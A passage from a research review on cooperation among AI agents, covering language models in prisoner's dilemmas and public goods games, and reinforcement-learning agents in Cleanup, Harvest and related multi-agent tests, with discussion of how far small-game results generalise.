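The four dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who may keep the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus, so both have a reason to undercut the other. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players.

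With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the results of the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a third party whose rule everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1. If the other player defects, both choices give 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

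A contract changes the payoffs through enforceable payments between players. If a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2, the cooperator ends up with 2 and the defector with 1. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to that game. The table gives average payoffs over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

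| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation | Fuller reputation | Mediation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
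| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Contracts worked best overall, particularly for the Gemini models, which scored above 1 because payments can give one player more than full cooperation would, at the others' expense. Claude did better with mediation, since it was sometimes too generous under contracts when GPT-4o or Qwen defected. GPT-4o did best with plain repetition. It often failed to delegate to the mediator, and sometimes recognised the best move but chose randomly instead, to stay unpredictable.

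The theory allows full cooperation under all of these mechanisms, so the poor results for reputation are surprising. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Fuller records made the results worse, possibly because the models handle long histories badly.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which better-scoring models became more common. Average scores rose to 0.99 or more with repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. The increases occurred partly because weaker players such as GPT-4o disappeared.

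All the models were instructed to pursue their own points, so the experiments did not include a hostile player. In the prisoner's dilemma examples above, a hostile player could not reduce a delegating partner's payoff below 1, the payoff for mutual defection. But it could block any contract, because a contract takes effect only if every player accepts the winning proposal.

### Models that write strategies in advance

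Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models for complete strategies instead of individual moves. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, then turned them into code. They did this under three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation.

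The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Agents with higher scores were more likely to replace others, and each simulation ran until all twelve had the same attitude. When the population started with four agents of each kind, cooperative agents won more often than either of the others in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral agents narrowly won the other two, but their strategies almost always cooperated with each other, so these results also largely favored cooperation.

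The table shows how often aggressive agents took over. In the noise condition, each move had a 10 per cent chance of changing to its opposite. In the aggressive-majority condition, eight of the twelve agents were aggressive.

| Model | Equal start, direct prompt (%) | Equal start with noise, direct prompt (%) | Aggressive majority, direct prompt (%) | Aggressive majority, disguised prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
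| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 46 |

Noise made aggressive outcomes more common in all 12 combinations, as the earlier calculations for tit-for-tat would suggest. In three combinations, aggressive agents won more than a third of simulations, the share expected by chance. With both noise and an aggressive majority, they won 52 to 77 per cent of simulations, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance. Noise reduced cooperative outcomes by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

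The main result, which Zúñiga Bolívar calls a cooperative bias, reflects how well the models' strategies perform, because the prompts specified which attitude each strategy should take. A model can therefore look cooperative because it writes poor aggressive strategies. Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated and earned barely more than 1 point per round against any kind of opponent, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 against each other.

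### One-word messages and written lessons

Communication might let models avoid mutual defection without a mediator or contract. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in a four-player Stag Hunt. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication. When each model could send one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

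In a Stag Hunt, nobody gains by abandoning a group that is cooperating, so players only need to be confident that the others will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a player can gain by breaking a promise to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou tested a game closer to the prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Allowing messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because players who announced cooperative intentions were exploited and punished.

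When the researchers multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6, messages brought contributions to 100 per cent and slightly raised payoffs. But if four players share the pot equally, a player who contributes a token gets a full token back at a multiplier of 4, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a series of games. The models played two kinds of three-round prisoner's dilemma and a three-round public goods game before the ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to later prompts. This training lowered payoffs in the final game by 27.4 per cent, from 211.7 without it to 153.6. Models often justified defecting by citing lessons from the short games, where cooperation had failed.

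The lessons themselves, only a few paragraphs in the prompt, seem to have turned useful practice into a handicap. When the researchers replaced them with neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully, models that had played the same games averaged 251.1. Each condition had only about 30 trials, and the researchers didn't try lessons written by people or a series that began with cooperative games.

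### The same persona in another format

Details that researchers consider irrelevant might also change behaviour as much as advice does. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied three such details in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave the players the same strategic persona as plain text, a fuller description or a table. They also framed the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and recorded its history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

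The next table shows the largest change in cooperation that each detail caused when two copies of a model played each other. Each condition had 30 runs.

| Detail varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 points | 77.7 points | 36.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 points | 3.3 points | 9.0 points (not significant) | 8.8 points |
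| Format of the history | 6.2 points | 2.7 points (not significant) | 13.8 points (not significant) | 1.0 point (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the plain persona and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive one. Ye and colleagues designed the personas to match in content, but a longer description may emphasise some traits more than others. The other two details had much smaller effects on every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, for which framing mattered slightly more than persona format.

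Ye and colleagues then measured the effect of switching from the plain to the descriptive persona against four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. For GPT-5.2, the average change was 27.1 points, compared with 75.2 when two copies played each other. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46.2 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 28.7 points), but smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2 (by 8.8 points).

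A small increase in a player's tendency to return cooperation can have a much larger effect when it plays a copy of itself than when it plays a random opponent. Suppose a player cooperates in the first round, then cooperates 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates and 5 per cent of the time after its opponent defects. Raising the 93 per cent to 99 increases its average cooperation over ten rounds from 54 to 57 per cent against a random opponent, but from 77 to 96 per cent against a copy of itself, because each player's cooperation makes the other more likely to cooperate in the next round.

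However, this comparison probably overstates the effect of interaction. Both copies of the model received the changed persona, whereas only one player changed in the games against fixed opponents. Three of those four opponents also ignored the model's moves, so they could not amplify a change in its play. Results for tit-for-tat alone would make a better comparison.

### What a model believes about its opponent

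A cooperation rate doesn't show whether a model defects out of greed or because it has misjudged its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) tries to distinguish the two using the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five types of opponent: constant cooperators, constant defectors, random players, tit-for-tat and permanent retaliators. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds, but not the name of the game or the opponent's strategy.

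The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked it multiple-choice questions about what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do next, and recorded the probability of each answer. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent tended to predict later changes in its choice of move more than the reverse. The belief typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector, but only after 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. The choice of move settled near the end against every opponent.

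In one game against a constant cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds, correctly inferred that its opponent would never retaliate, and defected for the remaining 23. Defecting was the best reply to this opponent for a selfish player.

Against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half of the rounds with a wrong belief about its opponent. In 94.6 per cent of those rounds, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning before abandoning it. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector and kept defecting. That belief can be reasonable, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once, since tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the next round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this test loses 1 point, while restoring cooperation gains 2 points per round.

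The model could also play well without identifying its opponent. It recognised random players only 26 per cent of the time but usually made the best move against them, which is to defect. The evidence comes from a single small model, and a belief can predict a later choice without causing it. However, Das and Dube found that removing individual sentences from the reasoning changed what the model was likely to write next, so the reasoning was not just an explanation added afterwards.

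### Has the model seen this game before?

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma might give the textbook answer even if it would act differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives. Tewolde and colleagues tested models on four games and found that they did best in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers suspected that this game was either simpler than the others or more common in training data, but did not test which.

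Hiding the name of the prisoner's dilemma does little to disguise the game. In Das and Dube's experiments, the model's reasoning still refers to the moves as "Cooperate" and "Defect". Affonso replaced those words with letters, but the standard version kept Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Affonso also tested versions with other payoffs, but the main results pool all these versions with different games, so they can't show whether unfamiliar numbers changed behaviour.

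Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompts offer better evidence. In all four models, strategies with the same attitude differed more in how often they cooperated when the prompt presented the game as a real situation. Aggressive agents' win rate from a majority position also rose by 20 to 41 percentage points. Both results would make sense if the direct prompt led models to recall a few standard strategies, such as near-constant defection, that earn little against opponents who retaliate. But the disguise also added a setting with its own associations, and the model then translated its strategy back into the original game before any matches took place.

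Models respond to changes in incentives, so recognizing the game and repeating the standard advice to defect can't fully explain their behavior. Most of the models in *CoopEval* had almost always defected, but average scores rose from 0.07 to 0.80 when contracts changed the games' payoffs.

### A disposition or a response to a prompt

Affonso calls the differences between models "strategic personalities". The close agreement among the larger Claude models supports this reading, especially since the names of the moves varied at random. Zúñiga Bolívar found similar stability across model generations. Under the direct prompt, 49 per cent of outcomes were cooperative for strategies written by both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while aggressive outcomes made up 4 per cent for the former and 2 per cent for the latter.

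But each of these comparisons kept the prompt style fixed. Changing the format of a persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 percentage points, more than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Madmoun and Lahlou's neutral lessons also show that the same models can do much better or worse after the same games, depending on the text that accompanies the games.

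Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the single-round games of *CoopEval* but cooperated 32.2 per cent of the time in the last round of Affonso's games, although it had nothing to gain from cooperating in either case. In *CoopEval*, it was told to maximise its own points and had no shared history with its partner, and either could explain the difference. Model rankings also depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's games (70.9 against 28.5 per cent), but aggressive agents won only 2 per cent of the time with either model's strategies under Zúñiga Bolívar's direct prompt.

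How models respond to an opponent seems more stable than their overall cooperation rate. In Affonso's data, 24 of the 25 models cooperated more after the opponent cooperated than after it defected, although the difference was tiny for GPT-5 Nano. It is therefore safer to say that a model reciprocates under a given kind of prompt than that it cooperates 70 per cent of the time.

An attacker can also exploit the models' sensitivity to prompts. A constant defector has to play the game to do harm, and most of the models soon stop cooperating with it, but someone who can edit the prompt can do harm without playing. When Ye and colleagues switched two copies of GPT-5.2 from the plain persona to the descriptive one, each lost an average of 1.48 points per round, although neither had a hostile opponent.

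## From small games to larger ones

In most of the games described so far, a player chooses between two or three moves. Researchers have tried some of the same methods in larger games, where agents walk around a grid and cooperation takes many moves. Two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, come up repeatedly.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river beside them, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward, and the new apples go to whoever reaches them first. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, the river starts out so dirty that no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans it.

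Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby, and it grows back sooner when there are more of them. Whoever eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but no more apples grow there for anyone. Agents can also fire a beam at one another. In the version Mohamed and colleagues used, a hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the victim's by 50. In other versions, it removes the victim from play for a while.

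Distance matters in both games. In Cleanup, an agent that goes to the river leaves the apples to the others. Rewards can also arrive much later. An Escape Room episode lasts at most five steps, while Mohamed and colleagues ran Cleanup and Harvest in episodes of 1,000 steps. If an agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, an apple that grows 100 steps after the cleaning counts as only 0.37 of an apple towards the learned value of cleaning. In some versions agents see only part of the map, so they may not know whether anyone cleaned, or who did.

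Larger games also offer more ways to cooperate. Two agents in Cleanup can specialise, take turns or each clean part of the river. No single move counts as cooperation, since eating an apple in Harvest does little harm in a full patch and a lot in a nearly empty one. Researchers therefore have to judge behaviour over time or rely on totals such as the collective return.

### Agents that pay each other in Cleanup

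Yang and colleagues tested LIO, in which each agent learns what rewards to give the others, in two-player Cleanup on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares. On both maps, the LIO agents came close to the return of a centralised learner trained on the agents' combined reward. One agent cleaned, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but they then competed for the apples, which lowered their total return.

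The division of labour that LIO found in the Escape Room therefore carried over to a game with distance and delay. But Yang and colleagues had removed several other complications. Their agents could not turn, had no beam for attacking one another and saw the whole map. The part of each agent that set the payments also received a direct signal showing who had fired the cleaning beam. Yang and colleagues argue that fixing the agents' direction makes the dilemma harder, because a cleaner has to leave the apple field instead of cleaning from a distance. They are right about this, but seeing the whole map and having no attack beam probably make cooperation easier. The method also counted a payment of 2 as a loss of only 0.0002 to the giver.

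Cleanup also exposed a weakness that could not appear in the Escape Room, where an agent is either at the lever or not. In Cleanup, an agent can fire its cleaning beam and miss the waste. Yang and colleagues saved the apple collector at several points in training and measured the rewards it gave to scripted partners. Up to 35,000 episodes, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000, it rewarded misses too, probably because the partner it trained with now rarely missed and it had lost the ability to tell the two apart. A partner could have exploited this to collect rewards without cleaning.

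*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* reports much worse results for LIO. The paper introduces a rival method called LASE, in which an agent gives away part of its own reward, so that gifts cost their full price. The agent estimates how much reward it can expect after its partner's actual move and compares this with the average over the moves it thought the partner might make. For two agents, the share it gives is

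(value after the actual move − average value expected) / (best value − worst value)

with negative results counted as zero. Suppose an agent expects 8 if its partner helps and 2 if it doesn't, and thinks the two equally likely. If the partner helps, the agent gives it (8 − 5)/6, or half of its reward. By the same formula, a partner whose help the agent was certain of would get nothing.

The four larger test games were Coin Game, a version of Cleanup, a Stag Hunt on a grid, and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, clearing a drift gives every agent a reward of 6, but the agent that clears it loses 4, so four agents can earn a total of 120 by clearing all six drifts. LIO did poorly in all four games. LASE came close to the best possible total in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, but was further from it in Coin Game and Cleanup.

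The Cleanup results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, but the games differed. The later version had four agents instead of two and no cleaning beam, so an agent had to walk to each piece of waste. The experiments don't show which change mattered, or whether LIO needed different settings. The paper notes that someone has to choose LIO's payment scale by hand for each game. The researchers who ran the comparison also designed the competing method, LASE. Their results are good evidence that LIO does not work in a new game without adjustment, but they don't count against payments in general, because LASE's agents also pay one another.

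A LASE agent also played Cleanup with three agents that did not learn. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one moved at random. The LASE agent gave larger shares of its reward to the cleaner than to the apple collector. This limits what a defector can get in gifts, but the defector still keeps every apple it eats. In another test, one LASE agent joined three selfish learners, and its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. In the same position, an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

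### Designers in larger games

Guresti and colleagues also tested IQ-Flow, the designer that learns from recorded play and sets incentives for everyone, in two-player Cleanup on the 7 × 7 map. Agents under IQ-Flow did as well as agents that shared all their rewards equally, and those under the earlier designer MetaGrad came close. MetaGrad also gave incentives to the agent that collected apples, which did not need them, whereas IQ-Flow learned to give them only to the agent that cleaned.

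However, IQ-Flow's results in Cleanup became erratic late in training. Guresti and colleagues explain that the agents' policies no longer tracked the incentives, so they replaced the agents with untrained ones every 1,000 episodes. IQ-Flow is meant to suit any agent that pursues its own reward, so the same problem could arise in long-running systems, where nobody may be able to reset the participants. In a more encouraging second experiment, the researchers froze a finished set of incentives and trained new agents under it. These agents learned faster and earned more than agents that shared their rewards. The incentives therefore worked on new agents, though these were of the same kind and on the same map.

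The Escape Room was also too easy to show which parts of IQ-Flow mattered. Removing the penalties that discourage unnecessary incentives made no clear difference there, but in Cleanup the version with both penalties did best.

Gasztowtt and colleagues also tested their language-model designer in larger games, including Harvest, and reported that it again learned from much less play than earlier designers. But the Escape Room experiments had shown that this speed depended on a description of the game that the model could understand, and a game about harvesting apples is easy to describe.

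### One family of methods in three games

In the Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues ran the same methods, in which agents estimate one another's rewards from their own experience. With a benevolent preference, an agent gains when the others do well. With inequity aversion, it loses when rewards are unequal. The agent then trains on

own reward − α × (how far others are ahead of it) − β × (how far it is ahead of others)

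with both gaps averaged over the other agents. The gaps come from running totals in which recent rewards count most. Some versions also added a "look-ahead", an estimate of what each agent was likely to earn next.

The table compares two of the methods. "True rewards" means agents could see what the others earned instead of estimating it.

| | Escape Room, 5 agents | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 7 agents |
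|---|---|---|---|
| **Benevolence, used to weight policy updates** | Reaches the optimum of 17 | Produces about as much as with true rewards | Doubles the return of ordinary learners, but produces less than with true rewards |
| **Inequity aversion with look-ahead, added to the reward** | Reaches the optimum of 17 | Produces more than with true rewards, and shares it evenly | Keeps harvesting, while agents with true rewards average −1,935 |

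The general finding carried over: in all three games, the best agents that estimated others' rewards did better than ordinary selfish learners. The details carried over less well. Inequity aversion worked in the Escape Room, but in Harvest the agents that saw true rewards almost stopped harvesting or attacked one another. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. Each hit lowers the group's return by 51, so a return of −1,935 is equivalent to about 38 hits per episode. This danger could not have appeared in the Escape Room, which has no weapon. The agents that estimated rewards avoided it partly because tuning had given them a weaker penalty for being behind.

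Inequity aversion caused a different problem in Cleanup, where agents that saw true rewards stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears to be ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. The look-ahead corrected this by counting the cleaner's future apples.

The same correction failed when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window. The look-ahead evaluated each agent on a different part of the map, so agents reacted to gaps between them that did not exist. Cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed. Removing the look-ahead partly restored it, and adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards destroyed their cooperation. Benevolent agents kept cooperating with the smaller view. A test in which agents saw the whole map would have favoured the look-ahead, even though it does harm when they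 see only part of it.

High production also concealed how unequally the agents shared it. The most productive agents in Cleanup were benevolent ones with true rewards, which ate 1,530 apples between them. The richest ate a third of these. The poorest two did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and one agent earned nothing. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls sharply when anyone is left with very little:

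Nash welfare = exp(average of log(1 + each agent's return)) − 1

Five agents with 300 apples each have a Nash welfare of 300. If four have 375 each and one has none, the average is still 300 but Nash welfare is about 114. The most productive group had a Nash welfare of 70. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and look-ahead produced about 12 per cent fewer apples but had a Nash welfare of 270, because all five shared the cleaning and the eating almost equally.

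### Help that nobody sees

In the Escape Room, every agent sees who is at the lever. LIO depends on this, as do tit-for-tat and other forms of reciprocity. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards studied a task in which agents do not see the help they receive.

Two agents move around a grid, and each has a locked door. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are open. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it has to put it down where the other can find it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never touched it.

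The task is not a social dilemma, because an agent loses nothing by leaving the key once its own door is open. Even so, agents trained with any of the nine learning algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With several of the more elaborate algorithms, which were designed for teams, the agents almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

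The researchers then let each agent observe its own last action, so that it could connect dropping the key with the later reward. Plain policy-gradient agents now succeeded much more often than random ones, though unevenly. The other algorithms given this information still failed. Malenfant and Richards also derived a correction that accounts for how the shared reward depends on a partner that is also learning. A version that used only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest results, but the researchers had to separate individual from shared reward in advance. LOLA, which anticipates the partner's next learning step, reached a similar success rate but learned less steadily.

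A group can therefore fail to cooperate even when nobody is selfish, which complicates any test for interference. An agent that can't find the key doesn't know whether its partner is keeping it, has dropped it somewhere else or hasn't found it either. An agent that reciprocates could punish an honest partner for bad luck. Malenfant and Richards point out that real settings may be easier in some ways, because agents may be able to talk, see more or remember more than the agents in their study could. They mainly studied the two-agent version and did not fully explain why the widely used PPO algorithms failed.

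### Agents with unequal rewards

The players in the standard prisoner's dilemma face the same payoffs, so if one earns more than the other, it has defected. Many methods for promoting fairness rely on this. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) shows how these methods can fail when the players differ.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers. The column player has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence.

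| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose both players are inequity-averse, with the α and β from the formula above, and the row player cooperates. Without the extra five years, the column player would get −1 for cooperating and 0 − 3β for defecting, since defection would put it three years ahead. It would prefer to cooperate whenever β is above one third. With the extra years, it gets −6 − 5α for cooperating and −5 − 2α for defecting, so defection is better by 1 + 3α. The inequity penalty was meant to support cooperation, but here it gives the player a stronger reason to defect the more that player dislikes being behind.

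Demir and colleagues found similar effects in Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the high earners. With another fairness method, which penalises agents for having more or less than an equal share, both groups fired about equally often but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners to reduce the gap. Someone who saw only the attacks might have mistaken the low earners for hostile agents, although they were following a rule intended to make them fair.

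As a remedy, Demir and colleagues proposed comparing each agent with its own record. They rescaled an agent's recent reward so that its lowest value so far counts as 0 and its highest as 1. In the prison example, using each player's full range of payoffs, mutual cooperation gives both players 0.67, which leaves no inequality between them. They also gave agents with more influence a stronger social motive, and let agents learn how the others were doing from those they could see. Together, these changes increased cooperation in both Harvest and Coin Game and removed the signs of targeted attacks.

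A designer still has to choose how much to strengthen each agent's social motive. The last change also relies on agents to pass on accurate information about themselves and others. An agent might persuade the rest to hold back by falsely claiming to be doing badly, but the experiments did not include such an agent.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder difference in Cleanup by giving two of the five agents a reward of 2 for each apple. Agents still reached a more even division when they estimated others' rewards from their own experience than when they saw the true rewards. But no method directed more apples to the agents that valued them most.

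### Cooperative agents that disagree

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious joint goal. In the 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argue that this makes the game a poor model of many negotiations, where people may all want an agreement but prefer different ones.

In one version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total, and always choosing Stravinsky gives the most equal result. Alternating gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product, another common standard of fairness. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, all three standards lead to the same choice.

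Stastny and colleagues trained agents for the repeated game and then paired agents from different training runs. They used LOLA and a form of tit-for-tat that follows a chosen standard of fairness and punishes any departure from it.

| Pairing | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, from different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both seek the highest total, from different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
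| Both seek equality, from different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One seeks the highest total and the other equality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last pairing, each agent would have cooperated well with a partner like itself, but together they earned nothing, as bad a result as any saboteur could have caused. The experiment is very small, but most of the studies described so far test agents with the partners they trained with, and so would not reveal this problem.

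The same kind of dispute can arise in the Escape Room. In ER(2,1), if one agent refuses to pull the lever for a reward of less than 6 and the other refuses to give more than 4, the door stays shut, although either amount would leave both better off. Two LIO agents settle on an amount during training, but agents from different developers might start with incompatible demands.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents could announce all the standards they would accept and choose at random from any they have in common. This avoids many failures but rewards stubbornness, because an agent that accepts only its favourite standard will always get it if the other agent accepts both.

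### Groups that admit newcomers

Training agents together also means that they never meet newcomers. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests from DeepMind that places trained agents among others they have never met. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others, so a group that cooperates only with its own members can score badly.

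Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied the effect of a newcomer in GovSim, a simulation where language models share a resource and discuss how to use it. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Five agents each decide how much to catch every month, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. After a group had learned to fish sustainably, the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was to maximise its own catch. The group then found it harder to preserve the fish.

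Such a group has little time to respond. Suppose four agents keep catching 10 tons each while the newcomer takes 30. After the first month, 30 tons remain and double to 60. If the four take their usual 40 in the second month, the newcomer takes the last 20. The group therefore has one month to notice and cut its catch, but doing so leaves more for the newcomer. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player can respond to a defector by defecting without depleting a resource needed for the next round.

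### The case for small games and the case against

Small games let researchers work out why something happens. With only four pairs of payoffs, they can show that an aversion to inequality can reward defection, and the attacks that Demir and colleagues observed in Harvest fit that explanation. The cause would have been harder to find in Harvest alone, because agents there differ in position, timing and luck as well as in reward. The key-and-doors task was similarly simple, with two agents, one key and no conflict of interest, so Malenfant and Richards could rule out selfishness as the reason for failure.

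The argument against small games is that they can leave out a factor that would have changed the result. For example, inequity aversion looks safe in a game without weapons, and agents look ready to meet strangers in a game where they all agree on what cooperation means. Running the same game more times would not reveal either mistake, and could make a researcher more confident in it.

A larger game helps only if it restores an important feature that the smaller game left out. The Cleanup experiments with LIO added distance and delay but not partial observability or attacks. PIMbot's simulated robots moved through a more realistic space but played the same game, so the tests could provide little evidence about other kinds of task.

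### Four kinds of claim

How far a result from a small game carries over depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The easiest conclusion to support is that a mechanism can fail, because one clear case is enough. The same failure can occur elsewhere only if the conditions that caused it are present and nothing prevents it. The prison example meets these conditions in Harvest, where some agents earn less however they behave and comparing raw rewards gives them a reason to attack. It would not apply to a system that compares each agent's reward with that agent's own range.

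One example is enough to show that a mechanism can work, but relying on it elsewhere requires every condition behind that success to hold in the new setting, including conditions that nobody thought to list. In the Escape Room, LIO had visible actions, recipients that learn from any incentive they receive, and incentives that were never deducted from the reward used to train the giver's policy. A company whose agents pay one another real money would meet the first two conditions at best. The look-ahead that rescued inequity aversion in Cleanup turned out to depend on a full view of the environment.

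Claims that one method beats another are more fragile, because they depend on how well each method was tuned and what the researchers measured. For example, Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce MetaGrad's success in ER(10,5). In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with true rewards had the highest collective return, but agents with estimated rewards had the highest Nash welfare. A ranking is more likely to transfer if it holds in several games, under more than one measure, and when people with no stake in either method do the tuning.

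The hardest claim to support is that a particular system is cooperative, because it covers partners and situations that the test did not include. The agents in Bach or Stravinsky cooperated with their own kind but earned nothing when paired with a different kind. Language models can change their behaviour when only the format of a persona changes. To support such a claim, researchers would need to sample the situations in which people will use the system, including unfamiliar partners, unequal payoffs and opponents trained to exploit it.

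Economists have tested a similar claim about people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared the same participants' choices in several laboratory games with their social behaviour in the field and with their own reports of past behaviour. The choices in the games explained both poorly. A language model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma may be an equally poor guide to how it behaves outside the game.

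The comparison has limits. A person's decision to help on one occasion depends on mood and circumstances, so even a stable disposition would predict it poorly. Researchers can average out much of that variation in a model by running it thousands of times. But people carry habits and reputations from one situation to the next, while a model may treat each prompt as a fresh start. The comparison hardly applies to the small trained networks in this field. A network trained in the Escape Room can't play Cleanup, which has different observations and moves, so only the training method can carry over.
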